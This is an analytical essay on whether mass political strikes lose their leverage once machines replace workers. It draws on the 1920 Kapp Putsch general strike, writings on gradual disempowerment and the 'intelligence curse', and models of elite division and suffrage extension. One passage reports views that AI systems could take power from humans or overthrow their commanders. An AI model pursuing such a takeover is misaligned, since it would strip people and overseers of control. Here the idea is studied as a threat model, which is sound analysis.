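# Does the political strike become obsolete once elites need no workers?

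## What a political strike is and how it puts pressure on rulers

A political strike is a collective stoppage of work meant to change what a government does or who governs, rather than the terms of employment. Workers have used it to demand the vote, to bring down governments and, in Germany in 1920, to save one. It works because rulers need the work that stops. Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that this need could end because machines may come to do the work of factories, offices and armies more cheaply than people can. They argue that a mass strike would then do rulers no harm. Halting production is only one of the ways a strike puts pressure on a government, so judging this claim requires knowing the others too.

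Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, describes a strike as a collective, temporary refusal to work that workers use as leverage, usually to change what their employer does. Most strikes have no political aim and are wage strikes, over pay and conditions. Van der Velden (2024), in *The Future of Strikes and Trade Unions*, calls the strike the ultimate weapon of trade unions in these disputes. Strikes are much older than unions, and the best-known early example is a stoppage by tomb builders at Deir el-Medina in Egypt in 1155 BCE. A wage strike puts pressure directly on the employer, who can grant the demand and loses sales every day the strike lasts. In a political strike, much of the loss falls on employers who cannot grant the demand, and part of the pressure reaches the government indirectly, through lost tax revenue and business owners who urge it to settle.

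In a general strike, workers in many trades stop at once across a city or a country, perhaps over wages, but a political strike can be very small. In May 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, bus drivers there refused to carry arrested protesters to jail. Reddy reports that their union president defended them mainly on the ground of safety during the pandemic, which made legal sense. American law protects political speech in the street far more than political refusals at work, because a strike, unlike a march, interrupts a continuing relation of contract and property. Reddy thinks the line between economic and political strikes is hard to maintain, and the German strikers of 1920 crossed it within a week.

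A street protest needs only people with time and somewhere to gather, and they need not withhold anything. Protests and strikes often happen together. Van der Velden recalls that some 300,000 Dutch people took to the streets in 2004 alongside partly successful strikes, and that the official strike statistics contain no trace of them. People also use the word "strike" for students who leave class or tenants who withhold rent. Brecher (2020), in *The Power of the Powerless*, favors this wide sense but concedes that the school strikes for the climate would be far more powerful if workers joined them by stopping work. For the question of automation, the relevant sense is the narrow one, in which workers withhold their labor.

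Noncooperation means withholding work, service or obedience that others depend on. The strike is its main form, but a clerk who comes to work and deliberately loses every order he receives is practicing it too. Leverage is the ability to do enough harm, or withhold a large enough benefit, that the other side prefers to concede. The size of the demand therefore matters as much as the size of the stoppage. A one-day rail strike might be enough to change a pension bill but not to remove the government that drafted it. Strikers also lose wages and face empty shops, so any long strike becomes a contest over who can hold out.

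### Four effects of a strike

A strike cuts production, which reduces the taxes and export earnings that fund the state. Iranian oil workers did this to the Shah's government in 1978. The lost revenue can take weeks or months to weaken a ruler, but a strike can stop the state's own functions much sooner. A ruler needs trains to move troops, telephone exchanges to relay orders and clerks to pay soldiers, and can lose all of these in a day or two while the treasury is still full.

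Strikes also help opponents of a government see how many others share their view. Where opposition is dangerous, people can otherwise only guess at their neighbors' opinions. Because strikers give up pay and sometimes risk much worse, a strike is better evidence of conviction than grumbling is.

Officials, police officers and soldiers see the same evidence. Some may change sides because they sympathize with the strikers, others because they do not want to be the last people loyal to a ruler who is about to fall. Brecher (2025), in *Social Strikes vs. MAGA Tyranny*, names the Philippines in 1986, Serbia in 2000 and South Korea in 2024 as cases in which a leader's supporters abandoned him under pressure from mass mobilization. Brecher writes as an advocate, and his "social strikes" include several kinds of popular uprising, so the list cannot show how much of the pressure came from people stopping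 work.

### The general strike against the Kapp Putsch

The German case of March 1920 can be studied closely because it was short and witnesses recorded what stopped and when. The Treaty of Versailles required the sixteen-month-old republic to cut its army to 100,000 men and dissolve the Freikorps, volunteer units of former soldiers who mostly detested the revolution that had created the republic. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order to dissolve one of these units, Hermann Ehrhardt's naval brigade, and sent it to Berlin on the night of 12 to 13 March. When Gustav Noske, the defense minister, asked his generals to fight, all but one advised against it, arguing that the German army does not shoot at the German army.

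During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, the German government fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. About 5,000 soldiers occupied the ministries, and Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, declared himself chancellor. As the government's press chief left the Chancellery, he handed a call for a general strike to Arnold Brecht, an official who was staying behind. The call bore the names of the Social Democratic ministers. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, describes passing it to the press and telephoning his brother at half past six to ask what he would do in his place. His brother did not know, but said he would fill his own bathtub, because earlier strikes had taught him that the water would be cut off.

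The main federations of manual and white-collar workers backed the call the same afternoon, according to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider 2021). The Communists, who had at first refused, followed on 14 March, the Christian unions on the 15th and the civil servants' federation on the 16th. The strike began in Berlin on Sunday the 14th and spread nationwide on Monday, with 12 million people taking part. Kapp offered the union leader Carl Legien a share in his government. When Legien declined, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, and in several towns Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers and demonstrators. On 17 March, the fifth day of the coup, Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up.

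Of the four effects, the loss of production probably mattered least. Factories closed, but a few days were too short for lost tax revenue to hurt the new government. Kapp did run short of money, but that was because the Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay out wages for his soldiers. The refusal would have hurt him just as much if the factories had stayed open.

The strike also paralysed the state. According to Schneider, it stopped trains, trams and buses, the post, the telephone exchanges, the newspapers and the public offices. Electricity, gas and water failed in Berlin on 15 March, according to the online document collection GHDI. Kapp held the government quarter but had hardly any means of sending orders out of it.

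Kapp had little more success inside the ministries. Brecht remembered how bare the first decrees after the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he collected the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat. A man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, put on the coat and left with the stamps. Most senior officials in the Berlin ministries refused to serve Kapp too. In the eastern provinces many went over to him, and Prussia later removed three provincial governors, three district presidents and 88 county administrators because they had been ready to follow him.

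The strike's effect on public knowledge is harder to measure, but the sources give some idea of it. When Brecht left the Chancellery on Saturday morning, people were hurrying to work as usual, unaware that the government had changed. The artist Käthe Kollwitz, whose diary GHDI publishes in translation, saw people standing about in groups that day, stunned. By Monday the country's response was obvious. Many members of the Christian unions and the civil servants' federation had stopped work before their leaders asked them to, so the strike revealed an agreement that those leaders had not yet declared. The strikers even included supporters of the far left who loathed the government they were saving.

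The strike showed that twelve million people did not want Kapp, but not what they wanted in his place, and they disagreed badly about that. With no newspapers, Kollwitz depended on what her son heard as he cycled round the city. On 17 March he brought news that armed left-wing socialists were said to have stormed a barracks and to be on the march.

The strike seems to have had the most influence on commanders who had not yet chosen a side. It cannot explain the earliest refusals, because Brecht turned Kapp's men away on Saturday morning, before anyone had stopped work. Ehrhardt's brigade did not break up either. When a crowd jeered the brigade as it left Berlin on 18 March, the soldiers fired machine guns, killing 12 people and badly wounding 30. But *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review by Czitrich-Stahl and Holze, reports a regional study by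 Rainer Pöppinghege of one undecided commander, General von Watter, who led the military district in the Ruhr and sympathized with the putsch. Pöppinghege found that the force of the strike, together with the armed resistance of workers there, kept Watter from joining the putsch openly. Keeping such a commander neutral may be enough in a coup that lasts only five days, even if he never changes sides.

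Historians have long disagreed about how much the strike contributed to Kapp's defeat. Johannes Erger argued in 1967 that the civil servants' refusals and delays had defeated Kapp and that the strike alone would have been too weak, a view that prevailed in West Germany for decades. In East Germany, Erwin Könnemann and Hans-Joachim Krusch credited the Communist Party with the leading role. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze, though they write from the left themselves, reject that reading because the party had too few members to have played that role. They also suspect that Erger's account was popular partly because many people in the 1960s were worried by protest outside parliament and welcomed an example of dutiful officials. *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)* quotes the historian Erich Eyck, who credited both the strike and the higher civil servants. The case suited Sharp, an American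 theorist of nonviolent action, because he held that no ruler can govern without the cooperation of the ruled.

Brecht, who was there, attributed the coup's failure equally to the resistance of the working classes, the loyalty of most senior officials, and the shallowness of the whole venture. He was praising his own colleagues when he credited the officials, but his third cause matters because a coup with a broader following might have survived the same strike. He adds that the officials' choice was easier than the ones they faced later. Kapp had moved against the constitutional president, whereas in the last years of the republic the president himself appointed the new chancellors, including Hitler.

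It is hard to determine exactly how much the strike and the officials' refusal each contributed to Kapp's defeat, because they supported each other. Officials who ignored Kapp left him no administration to use against the strikers, and the strike left him no trains or telephones to bypass the officials. The dispute matters less for the question of automation than it did to the historians, because a permanent secretary's refusal, like a railwayman's, hurts a government only if it needs him.

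The strike was much better at stopping Kapp than at winning anything else. The union federations kept it going after his fall and presented nine demands, including the socialization of key industries, a purge of reactionaries from the administration and a decisive say in forming the new government. The Christian unions called this political blackmail and dropped out. Work resumed on 23 March in return for government promises, but Schneider writes that the government broke the essential parts of them. Troops put down the workers who fought on in the Ruhr, and the Social Democrats lost almost half their votes in the June election.

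### Full automation and elites

Full automation means that machines can do the work of the economy, the administration and the armed forces at lower cost than people, so nobody in power depends on human labor. People might still work, out of habit or because a law reserves some jobs for them. No country has reached full automation.

Elites are the people who control the state, the armed forces, or the capital and AI systems that produce most output. They may disagree with one another. For example, President Ebert, General von Lüttwitz and the directors of the Reichsbank were not on the same side in March 1920, though all were elites.

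Automation directly affects both production and the running of the state. If Kapp had taken over a capital with driverless trains, automatic telephone exchanges and software that paid his soldiers, there would have been no drivers, operators or cashiers to walk out. Emergency volunteers, many of them students and schoolchildren, replaced strikers on a small scale in Berlin. They kept the electric light on in the western districts, while Kollwitz's working-class neighborhood was dark and short of water, coal and vegetables. Strikers bear a larger share of the hardship a strike causes when substitutes can do more of the work.

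A surplus of workers can have a similar effect without new machines. In the spring of 1933 the German labor movement gave in to the Nazis without a fight. Schneider counts catastrophic mass unemployment among the reasons, along with the split between Social Democrats and Communists, the weakness of the unions, and resignation.

The present rarity of strikes in rich countries is weaker evidence. Van der Velden's strike index for 17 Western countries has been falling since about 1980. But he notes that some researchers thought the strike was withering away at the end of the 1950s, a few years before great waves of strikes in France, Italy and Britain. His index for Africa, Asia and Latin America began to rise again in 2001. Workers may strike rarely because their unions have shrunk or the law is against them, even when their employers and governments cannot do without them.

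Automation changes the other two effects only indirectly. People without jobs can still gather and show each other and the government how many they are. But they would have no wages to give up, so their turnout would be weaker evidence of how much they were prepared to lose. A strike can also sway soldiers and officials to change sides, but only while those jobs are still done by people. Brecher quotes a poem in which Bertolt Brecht tells a general that his tank has one fault: "it needs a driver." Fully automating the armed forces would remove the driver but leave the general and the few people who maintain and direct the machines. Any of them could still turn against a ruler, but the public would have to win them over by some means other than stopping work.

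## The argument that full automation makes the strike useless

The obsolescence thesis is the claim that a mass strike no longer gives people political leverage under full automation. Most writers who developed it mainly wanted to explain why governments and companies look after ordinary people at all, rather than to study strikes. Their answer was that both need people's work. If they are right, the strike is one of several protections people would lose once machines could do that work.

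### How the argument developed

Rudolf Laine made an early version of this argument in December 2024. Today, a rich person or a government that wants something done has to find capable people, judge their ability and persuade them to do it, and those people can refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, he argued, money can buy the result without anyone's agreement. Power then shifts from people who have only their work to offer to the owners of factories, data centers and software.

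A month later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out a more systematic version of the argument. Gradual disempowerment means the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People exert some of this influence deliberately, when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They exert the rest without trying, because a state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that this unintended influence may well matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

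Kulveit and colleagues say little about strikes. They list them with boycotts and charitable donations as ways to steer the economy, and they expect unions to lose leverage when employers can turn to AI. They say more about how the state depends on people. Governments need tax revenue from citizens, so they have reason to keep citizens productive. They also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and on officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they interpret and enforce the law. AI could replace people in each of these roles. Elections would continue, but the politicians who won them might leave most decisions to AI systems, asking them which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law meant.

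Laine returned to the subject in 2025 with Luke Drago in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the loss of incentive to invest in people once revenue comes from AI instead of human work, by analogy with states that depend on oil revenue. The paper argues that powerful actors care about ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they affect whether the powerful keep their position, through votes or credible threats. At present, these reasons reinforce each other. A government that taxes its citizens' work earns more if it builds schools and reliable courts, and educated citizens with legal rights are then better able to make demands of it. Silicon Valley companies similarly gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor.

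If AI did the work, governments would get most of their money from the companies that own or use it. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine say that a shift toward the revenue pattern of an oil state would show that the curse was taking hold. Even a well-meaning government might be unable to resist it, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that didn't.

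Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, brought the idea to a wider audience. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that democracy's balance of power depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that the economy's need for the population as a whole ultimately secures democracy, and that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He fears that a small group with enormous fortunes would then effectively control government policy. He adds little to the reasoning, which he says others have already supplied. His position also gives him an interest in people believing that the technology will be this powerful, and he told Axios that critics accuse him of hype. But the argument concerns what would follow from full automation, so it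 does not depend on his forecasts of when that might come.

The programmer Fernando Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, puts the strike much closer to the center. His essay was online by July 2026. It opens with the ways in which people can veto a political order by withdrawing from it: truck drivers stop the economy, police officers let a protest topple the government, soldiers mutiny. He then asks what makes any group powerful. In most of history it was weapons together with the ability to act as one. Voters in modern democracies are mostly unarmed, so they must have something that takes the place of violence, and he suggests that it is work. This gives him a formula:

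*A group has power if and only if it has (violence or work) and coordination.*

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were illiterate and scattered and could not act together. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every means of communication, so they could not organize either. Borretti expects AI to remove all the terms of the formula at once. Machines would do the essential work, and drones would defeat people with rifles. Surveillance would become so cheap that a state could assign a very capable analyst to every citizen, and citizens could no longer coordinate.

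The formula claims more than he needs to show that people would lose power. He needs only the claim that power requires violence or work. He admits that priests have held power without either but does not pursue the matter. Pensioners are a more awkward case. Among the reasons he might be wrong, he says that older people are the most powerful group in every Western country although they have no jobs. He could reply that they rely on the leverage of people who work, as he says office workers rely on truck drivers. The formula would then apply to whole societies rather than to groups within them, and the test would be a society made up entirely of pensioners.

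### The premises and three conclusions

These writers emphasize different things but share an argument. It has six premises, and its conclusion gets stronger at each stage.

1. Refusing to work gives people leverage only if the refusal would cost elites more than granting the demand.
2. A strike costs elites much only while they cannot cheaply replace the strikers.
3. Under full automation, machines can replace workers, clerks and soldiers at lower cost than people.
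4. Elites control the machines, and the machines do what elites want.

*Conclusion: strikes lose their force.*

5. All other noncooperation also works by denying elites something they need from the public, such as taxes, military service, purchases or obedience, and elites would no longer need any of it.

*Conclusion: all noncooperation loses its force.*

6. People have no other means of imposing costs on elites. Uprisings fail against automated police and armies, and votes bind elites only while something else forces them to respect the result.

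*Conclusion: people lose all leverage.*

The third premise is true by definition, so the only dispute about it is whether full automation will come. The second premise considers only the work lost in a strike. It leaves out the strike's effects on public knowledge and on the loyalty of officials. Automation would weaken those effects but not eliminate them.

Two of the writers doubt that the fourth premise would hold for long. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to AI systems at the expense of everyone, including the people who own them. Borretti expects the machines to overthrow the few humans who command them sooner or later. Strikers would gain nothing from this, because no person in the government would have the power to grant their demands.

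The argument depends most on the sixth premise, because someone who accepts that strikes will fail can still think that voters, sympathetic officials or a rival group within the elite would protect the public. Even supporters of the thesis disagree about this premise.

Amodei, who stays closest to the economic argument, fears that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage, but he still writes as though they will have another kind of power. He advises billionaires to support a good tax on extreme wealth because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", and a public with no leverage could not impose any tax. He also thinks the growing public backlash against AI could be a corrective, although he considers much of it misdirected. He may have in mind only the coming years, when people will still do most of the work.

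Drago and Laine extend the argument from workers to soldiers and officials, so they accept that noncooperation in general would lose its force. They think whether people keep any leverage depends on the kind of state they live in. *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that the fear of revolt has led some autocrats to share their oil money. Drago and Laine do not expect that fear to have the same effect under advanced AI, because a government could detect nearly every serious threat and defeat an uprising with cheap drones. They expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and call democracy a likely precondition for breaking it.

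A precondition may not be enough, and The Intelligence Curse doesn't claim that it is. Its discussion of the social contract allows that cultures and institutions can resist an incentive, though it predicts that incentives will shape societies in the long run. Its program relies heavily on building technology that keeps people economically useful. Such technology would make the third premise false, so people would not have to depend on votes with no economic power behind them.

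Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about votes. They think elections could continue but lose most of their effect, partly because a government would lose less by taking power back from citizens who contributed little to it. The disagreement is about whether voters can control a government that has no other reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues tentatively describe a danger that grows over time, and they propose measures against it, but they say nobody has a convincing plan.

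Borretti most directly states the strongest conclusion, that after full automation people would have no way to withdraw their consent. He is less sure of this than he sounds. The first version of the essay did not convince him, so he went on to write the formula. He thinks that if he is wrong, it is most likely because everyone with power has a reason to keep existing institutions going. Borretti (2026) later wrote in his September newsletter that he had gone from general optimism about AI to extreme concern.

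### What a strike costs a ruler

Leverage comes in degrees, but Borretti's formula treats work as something a group either has or lacks. An invented example shows how much a strike has to stop before a ruler gives in.

Suppose a ruler who thinks only of money earns 100 a month and faces a two-month strike. The strike stops a share *d* of the ruler's income, so enduring it costs 200*d*. Granting the strikers' demand costs 30, once. Conceding is therefore cheaper only if *d* exceeds 0.15. If the strike stops a fifth of the ruler's income, enduring it costs 40 and the ruler concedes. If it stops a tenth, enduring it costs 20 and the ruler waits.

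The ruler may also be able to break the strike by force, at a cost *c* that includes soldiers' pay and any damage they do. If force ends the strike immediately, the ruler concedes only when 30 is less than both 200*d* and *c*.

| Share of income stopped (*d*) | Cost of enduring | Cost of repression (*c*) | Cost of conceding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 30 | Concede |
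| 0.50 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Repress |
| 0.10 | 20 | 50 | 30 | Endure |
| 0.02 | 4 | 5 | 30 | Endure |

Repression seldom works this well. Soldiers can break up a picket line, but they may not know how to run a power station, and Kapp's threats to execute strike leaders in 1920 did not get the trains moving. Suppose force costs 20 and restores only half the lost income. If a strike stops half the economy, the ruler now pays 20 for the soldiers and still loses 50, so conceding at 30 is again better. Skills that are hard to replace therefore protect strikers by making the strike both more expensive for the ruler and harder to break.

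Full automation pushes *d* toward zero, and automated police might reduce *c* as well. In the last row of the table, where a strike stops 2 percent of the ruler's income, even very cheap repression costs more than doing nothing. A ruler who cared only about money would therefore have no reason to attack the strikers. If a ruler in this position did send in the police, that would suggest the strike threatened something other than income.

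At a *d* of 0.02 the ruler would still grant anything that cost less than 4, so a strike might win a better bus service long after it could no longer win a change in the tax system. Strikers can also hold out for longer, since a four-month strike needs a *d* of only 0.075 to win the same demand of 30. People without wages to lose might stay out for years if they had something to live on. But at a *d* of 0.01 they would need more than 30 months to win that demand, and at a *d* of zero they could not win it however long they stayed out.

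So far the example counts only lost income, which cannot explain why some political strikes succeed. A ruler might lose 1,000 by resigning, but only 200 from a two-month strike that stopped the entire economy. Kapp fell long before lost revenue could have forced him out. So let *p* be the amount by which the strike raises the ruler's chance of losing office, which is worth 1,000 to him. His expected loss from enduring the strike is now 200*d* + 1,000*p*. Even if the strike does not reduce income, he should grant a demand of 30 as soon as *p* exceeds 0.03.

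A three percent risk is low, so the obsolescence thesis requires an explanation of why a mass strike would hardly affect a ruler's hold on office, as well as why production would continue. Automation explains much of this, since a walkout could not paralyze a state run by software. But some of the risk might come from elsewhere, for example from a rival who took the strike as proof that the ruler was unpopular and decided to act, and the first four premises do not rule that out.

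### Jobs that give no leverage

One objection is that people will find new work, as they have before. Amodei recalls that 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and that workers later moved into industry and then into offices. He doubts this will happen again, because machines with the general abilities of a person would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful. He expects work to survive in what he calls the relational sector, which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as goods and services whose value lies partly in a person's involvement. As evidence, he points to cafés that are hiring more baristas and rolling back automation.

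Borretti accepts for the sake of argument that these jobs will exist but denies that they would give anyone power. If every podcaster in the world went on strike, he writes, nothing would happen. He thinks the same of personal chefs, craft brewers and boutique fitness instructors, whose work has little to do with keeping a country fed and supplied. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that although most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools.

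Borretti has chosen easy examples. The occupations he quotes from Imas include nurses, teachers and childcare workers, but not podcasters, and people would certainly notice a strike by nurses. Even so, these workers would lose much of their leverage under full automation. When childcare workers strike today, parents have to stay at home, so employers across the city lose a day's work. If everything were automated, the parents would have no essential work to miss, and the disruption would not spread beyond their homes. Nurses could still cause real suffering if their patients could not bear to be looked after by machines, but most of those patients would have no more influence over the government than the nurses did.

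Borretti raises a better objection himself. Rich countries have been moving into services for decades, so if leverage came only from material work, they should have become more authoritarian. He answers that in France, services make up about 80 percent of the economy, but strikes in the remaining 20 percent can still paralyze the country. Everyone else benefits from the power of truck drivers and dock workers. Borretti does not much like this answer because it is hard to falsify. If it is right, democracies could look healthy until machines replace the last essential workers, so no one could test it before then.

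If his answer is correct, though, the strike could become useless long before full automation. Nearly everyone might still have a job in a country that had automated its ports, freight and power stations. A general strike there would close the restaurants, theaters and gyms, and the government could wait for it to end.

Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He considers a future in which the jobs people keep make up a shrinking share of the economy, and he argues that on a strictly materialist view their leverage would shrink too. But a group's share of the economy is a poor guide to its leverage. Dock workers are a small part of any national economy, yet a dock strike can do a great deal of harm because so many other businesses depend on the port. Leicht partly allows for this in a note, where he says that some jobs might survive because people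 insist on having a human do them, and that these jobs might become a bottleneck. For instance, if a country's law allowed only human judges to pass sentence, a judges' strike would stop its criminal courts for as long as the law stayed in place.

Partial automation could even make some workers more powerful. Amodei describes how people who do the last 10 percent of a job become much more productive when machines do the other 90 percent. They also become very hard to do without. If a few thousand technicians kept all of a country's data centers running, their walkout could bring *d* close to 1. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. The power to strike might rise and fall in the same way, although far fewer people would hold it than the twelve million who stopped work in 1920.

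### Whether elites would still need consumers

People also matter to companies as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of the American economy, and a company that sells nothing will fail even if it employs nobody. If elites still needed buyers, a boycott might put pressure on them even when a strike no longer could.

Leicht replies that elites need somebody to consume what the machines produce, but a small group of owners could do that instead of the public. He gives this reply on behalf of the most cynical of the three views of social order he discusses. It is not quite his own view, but the economic argument deserves an answer.

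Leicht applies the same reasoning to people who live on welfare payments. Suppose the government takes 40 in tax from an AI company and gives it to citizens, who spend it on the company's products. The company gets its 40 back but gives up 40 worth of goods. If the citizens refuse to buy, the company keeps the goods. If the government abolishes the tax and the payments, the company also keeps the goods, or its owners use the machines to make something they would rather have. The owners never need the citizens' money, because it was theirs to begin with. Leicht concedes that money might circulate at a different speed without the payments, but he thinks a government could correct this more easily through interest rates and taxes.

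A few thousand rich families might be able to use everything that a modern economy produces without personally consuming it all. Drago and Laine suggest that powerful people might want to settle Mars or excavate the oceans, and that all of them would want to secure their position, which could use up vast resources. Companies would also sell land, energy and computing power to one another. In the extreme case, much of the economy could consist of trade that never involves an ordinary consumer.

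The reply works better for elites as a whole than for any one company. The owners of a baby-food factory cannot turn it into a rocket factory in a week, and they would lose badly if parents stopped buying. So a boycott could still hurt particular companies for a time, and their owners would have a selfish reason to want the public to keep its income. Leicht's argument shows that the economy could manage without mass consumption after an adjustment, but not that every member of the elite would want to make it.

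Citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned part of the machinery instead of living on payments. Their income would then be their own, and withholding their property could harm other people's interests. Leicht considers a proposal of this kind, universal basic compute, which would give everyone a share of computing power. He asks what would stop the powerful from taking the shares back if the owners had no other leverage. Courts and governments would have to keep enforcing property rights, even for people they did not need.

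Kulveit and colleagues add that public payments give the state leverage over its citizens, because a state that provides most people's income can threaten to withhold it. In the example of the ruler and the strike, *c* was the cost of sending in soldiers. If the ruler's opponents lived on public payments, the ruler could suspend those payments instead. This would save money, so *c* would be negative.

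## Divided elites as a source of popular leverage

The German ministers who called for a general strike in March 1920 belonged to the elite, but they were losing and needed the public's help. Their situation suggests a reply to the obsolescence thesis, which mostly treats elites as a single actor that either needs the public or doesn't. If elites are rivals, the public may have leverage without having to hurt any of them, because it can help one against another.

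Elite factionalism is rivalry among elite groups that may lead one of them to seek popular support against another. A faction that expects to lose has reason to offer the public rights or money, and the faction that expects to win may have to match the offer. In 1920, however, the ministers wanted people to stop work. Under full automation, no faction would gain anything from a strike, so the public's leverage would depend on what else it could offer.

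### Splits inside a regime

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the idea its best-known form in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), after a comparative project on the fall of dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America. They argued that every transition began, directly or indirectly, with a division inside the regime. Hard-liners believed that authoritarian rule could and should continue. Soft-liners thought the regime would eventually need elections to justify itself and wanted to open up while they could still set the terms. Their first concessions, such as easing censorship, made it safer for the public to speak and organize. People then often demanded much more than the soft-liners had meant to give.

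Brazil was one of the project's cases. General Ernesto Geisel, who became president in 1974, slowly relaxed military rule, partly to regain control of his own security services. Metalworkers near São Paulo used the opening to hold large strikes from 1978, and Brazilians elected a president directly in 1989. The split gave the public an opportunity, but people used it partly by striking. The project also concentrated on regimes that opened up, so it cannot show how often elites split without the regime opening up.

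Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow offer a more formal account, selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of this group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It may be millions of voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. Leaders keep the coalition loyal with private goods, which only its members receive, and public goods, which benefit everyone.

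The size of a leader's coalition determines whether private payments or public goods win more support for the same money. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend. Ten generals could get 100 each, which is probably more than any hospital system would be worth to a general. A thousand supporters could get only 1 each, so they would prefer hospitals that cost 1,000 in total and are worth 3 to each of them.

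Supporters also consider their prospects under a rival. If the rival needs 10 people and can choose them from a selectorate of 1,000, a general who changes sides has about one chance in a hundred of a place in the new coalition, so he will probably stay loyal even if the leader pays him badly. If the coalition is half the selectorate, his chance is one in two, and the leader has to treat him better. Leaders therefore prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, which a rigged election with universal suffrage gives them.

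Bueno de Mesquita has used the theory to explain why Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo so differently. In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and elected ministers. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he depended on little more than a paid armed force, and that force killed and maimed people to make them collect rubber.

Selectorate theory gives limited support to the argument that divided elites give the public leverage. A dictator today needs generals, police chiefs and tax officials, whereas one with automated forces might need only a few engineers. The theory predicts that such a dictator would provide more private goods to the engineers and fewer public goods to everyone else. A challenger would still need support, but would seek it from the engineers first and turn to the public only if the engineers refused.

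### Franchise reforms that served part of an elite

Nineteenth-century elites repeatedly extended the right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain this as a way of preventing revolution, but other scholars think some elites wanted a larger electorate for their own purposes. Aidt and Franck trace that view to the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb's 1966 work.

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) uses a simple example to show how an entire elite can gain from sharing the vote. In one version, 100 people have 1 unit of money each, and sewers would cost all 100 units and be worth 3 units to each person. Only 50 people, the elite, can vote. Two parties compete for office, and the second hears the first's promise before making its own. If the first promises sewers, the second can tax everyone and promise slightly more than 3 units each to 33 voters, a majority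 of the 50. Those 33 then get about 3 units each, the other 17 members of the elite get nothing, and nobody builds any sewers.

If all 100 people can vote, the second party can still afford to buy only 33 of them, which is no longer a majority, so it has to promise sewers as well. All 50 members of the old elite now get 3. The 33 favored voters are almost exactly as well off as before, and the other 17 are much better off. Since members of the elite may not know in advance which group they would be in, they all have a reason to support extending the vote.

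The people who gain the vote in this example have no power over the elite, either as workers or as rebels, so this theory is the most promising of the group for a world without human labor. In the fuller model, the elite is no longer unanimous, because the swing voters among them, whom politicians used to court, lose from the reform. It passes if the rest of the elite outnumber them. But if the elite wants no public good, every member opposes a wider vote, because new voters would only take a share of the money.

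Lizzeri and Persico apply the theory to Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Before 1832, some boroughs with as few as 100 voters sent members to Parliament while Manchester sent none. Drainage did not keep pace with the growth of cities, and life expectancy in the large provincial ones was only 29 years in the 1830s. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and epidemics that began in poor districts spread to rich ones. Many of the old town corporations spent their money on feasts and let land to their own members at low rents. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads.

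Poor relief, by contrast, fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. As Parliament widened the vote for its own elections, it gave property owners more say over relief, with up to six votes each for the wealthiest. Until 1917, people who received public assistance could not vote. The British elite paid for the sewers because it could not escape other people's diseases, but for decades it shared little of its income, and income is what most people would need under full automation.

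The wider vote did bring more in the long run. As Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge, unions won recognition and strikes became legal after the reform of 1867, and social spending rose after the 1890s. They claim only that pressure from below on British elites may not be the whole explanation. But by the 1890s British workers could both vote and withhold their labour, so this later progress cannot show what votes alone would have achieved.

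The example also depends on the elite being fairly large. Fifty people who divide 100 units among themselves get 2 each, so they would do better with sewers worth 3 to each of them. Five people would get 20 each and would not give that up for sewers. A cheaper public good would be easier to justify, and even five people might want protection from a pandemic. But an elite of a few thousand families that owned the machines would have much less reason to want public goods than the British middle classes did, especially if it could buy its own clean water and live far from everyone else.

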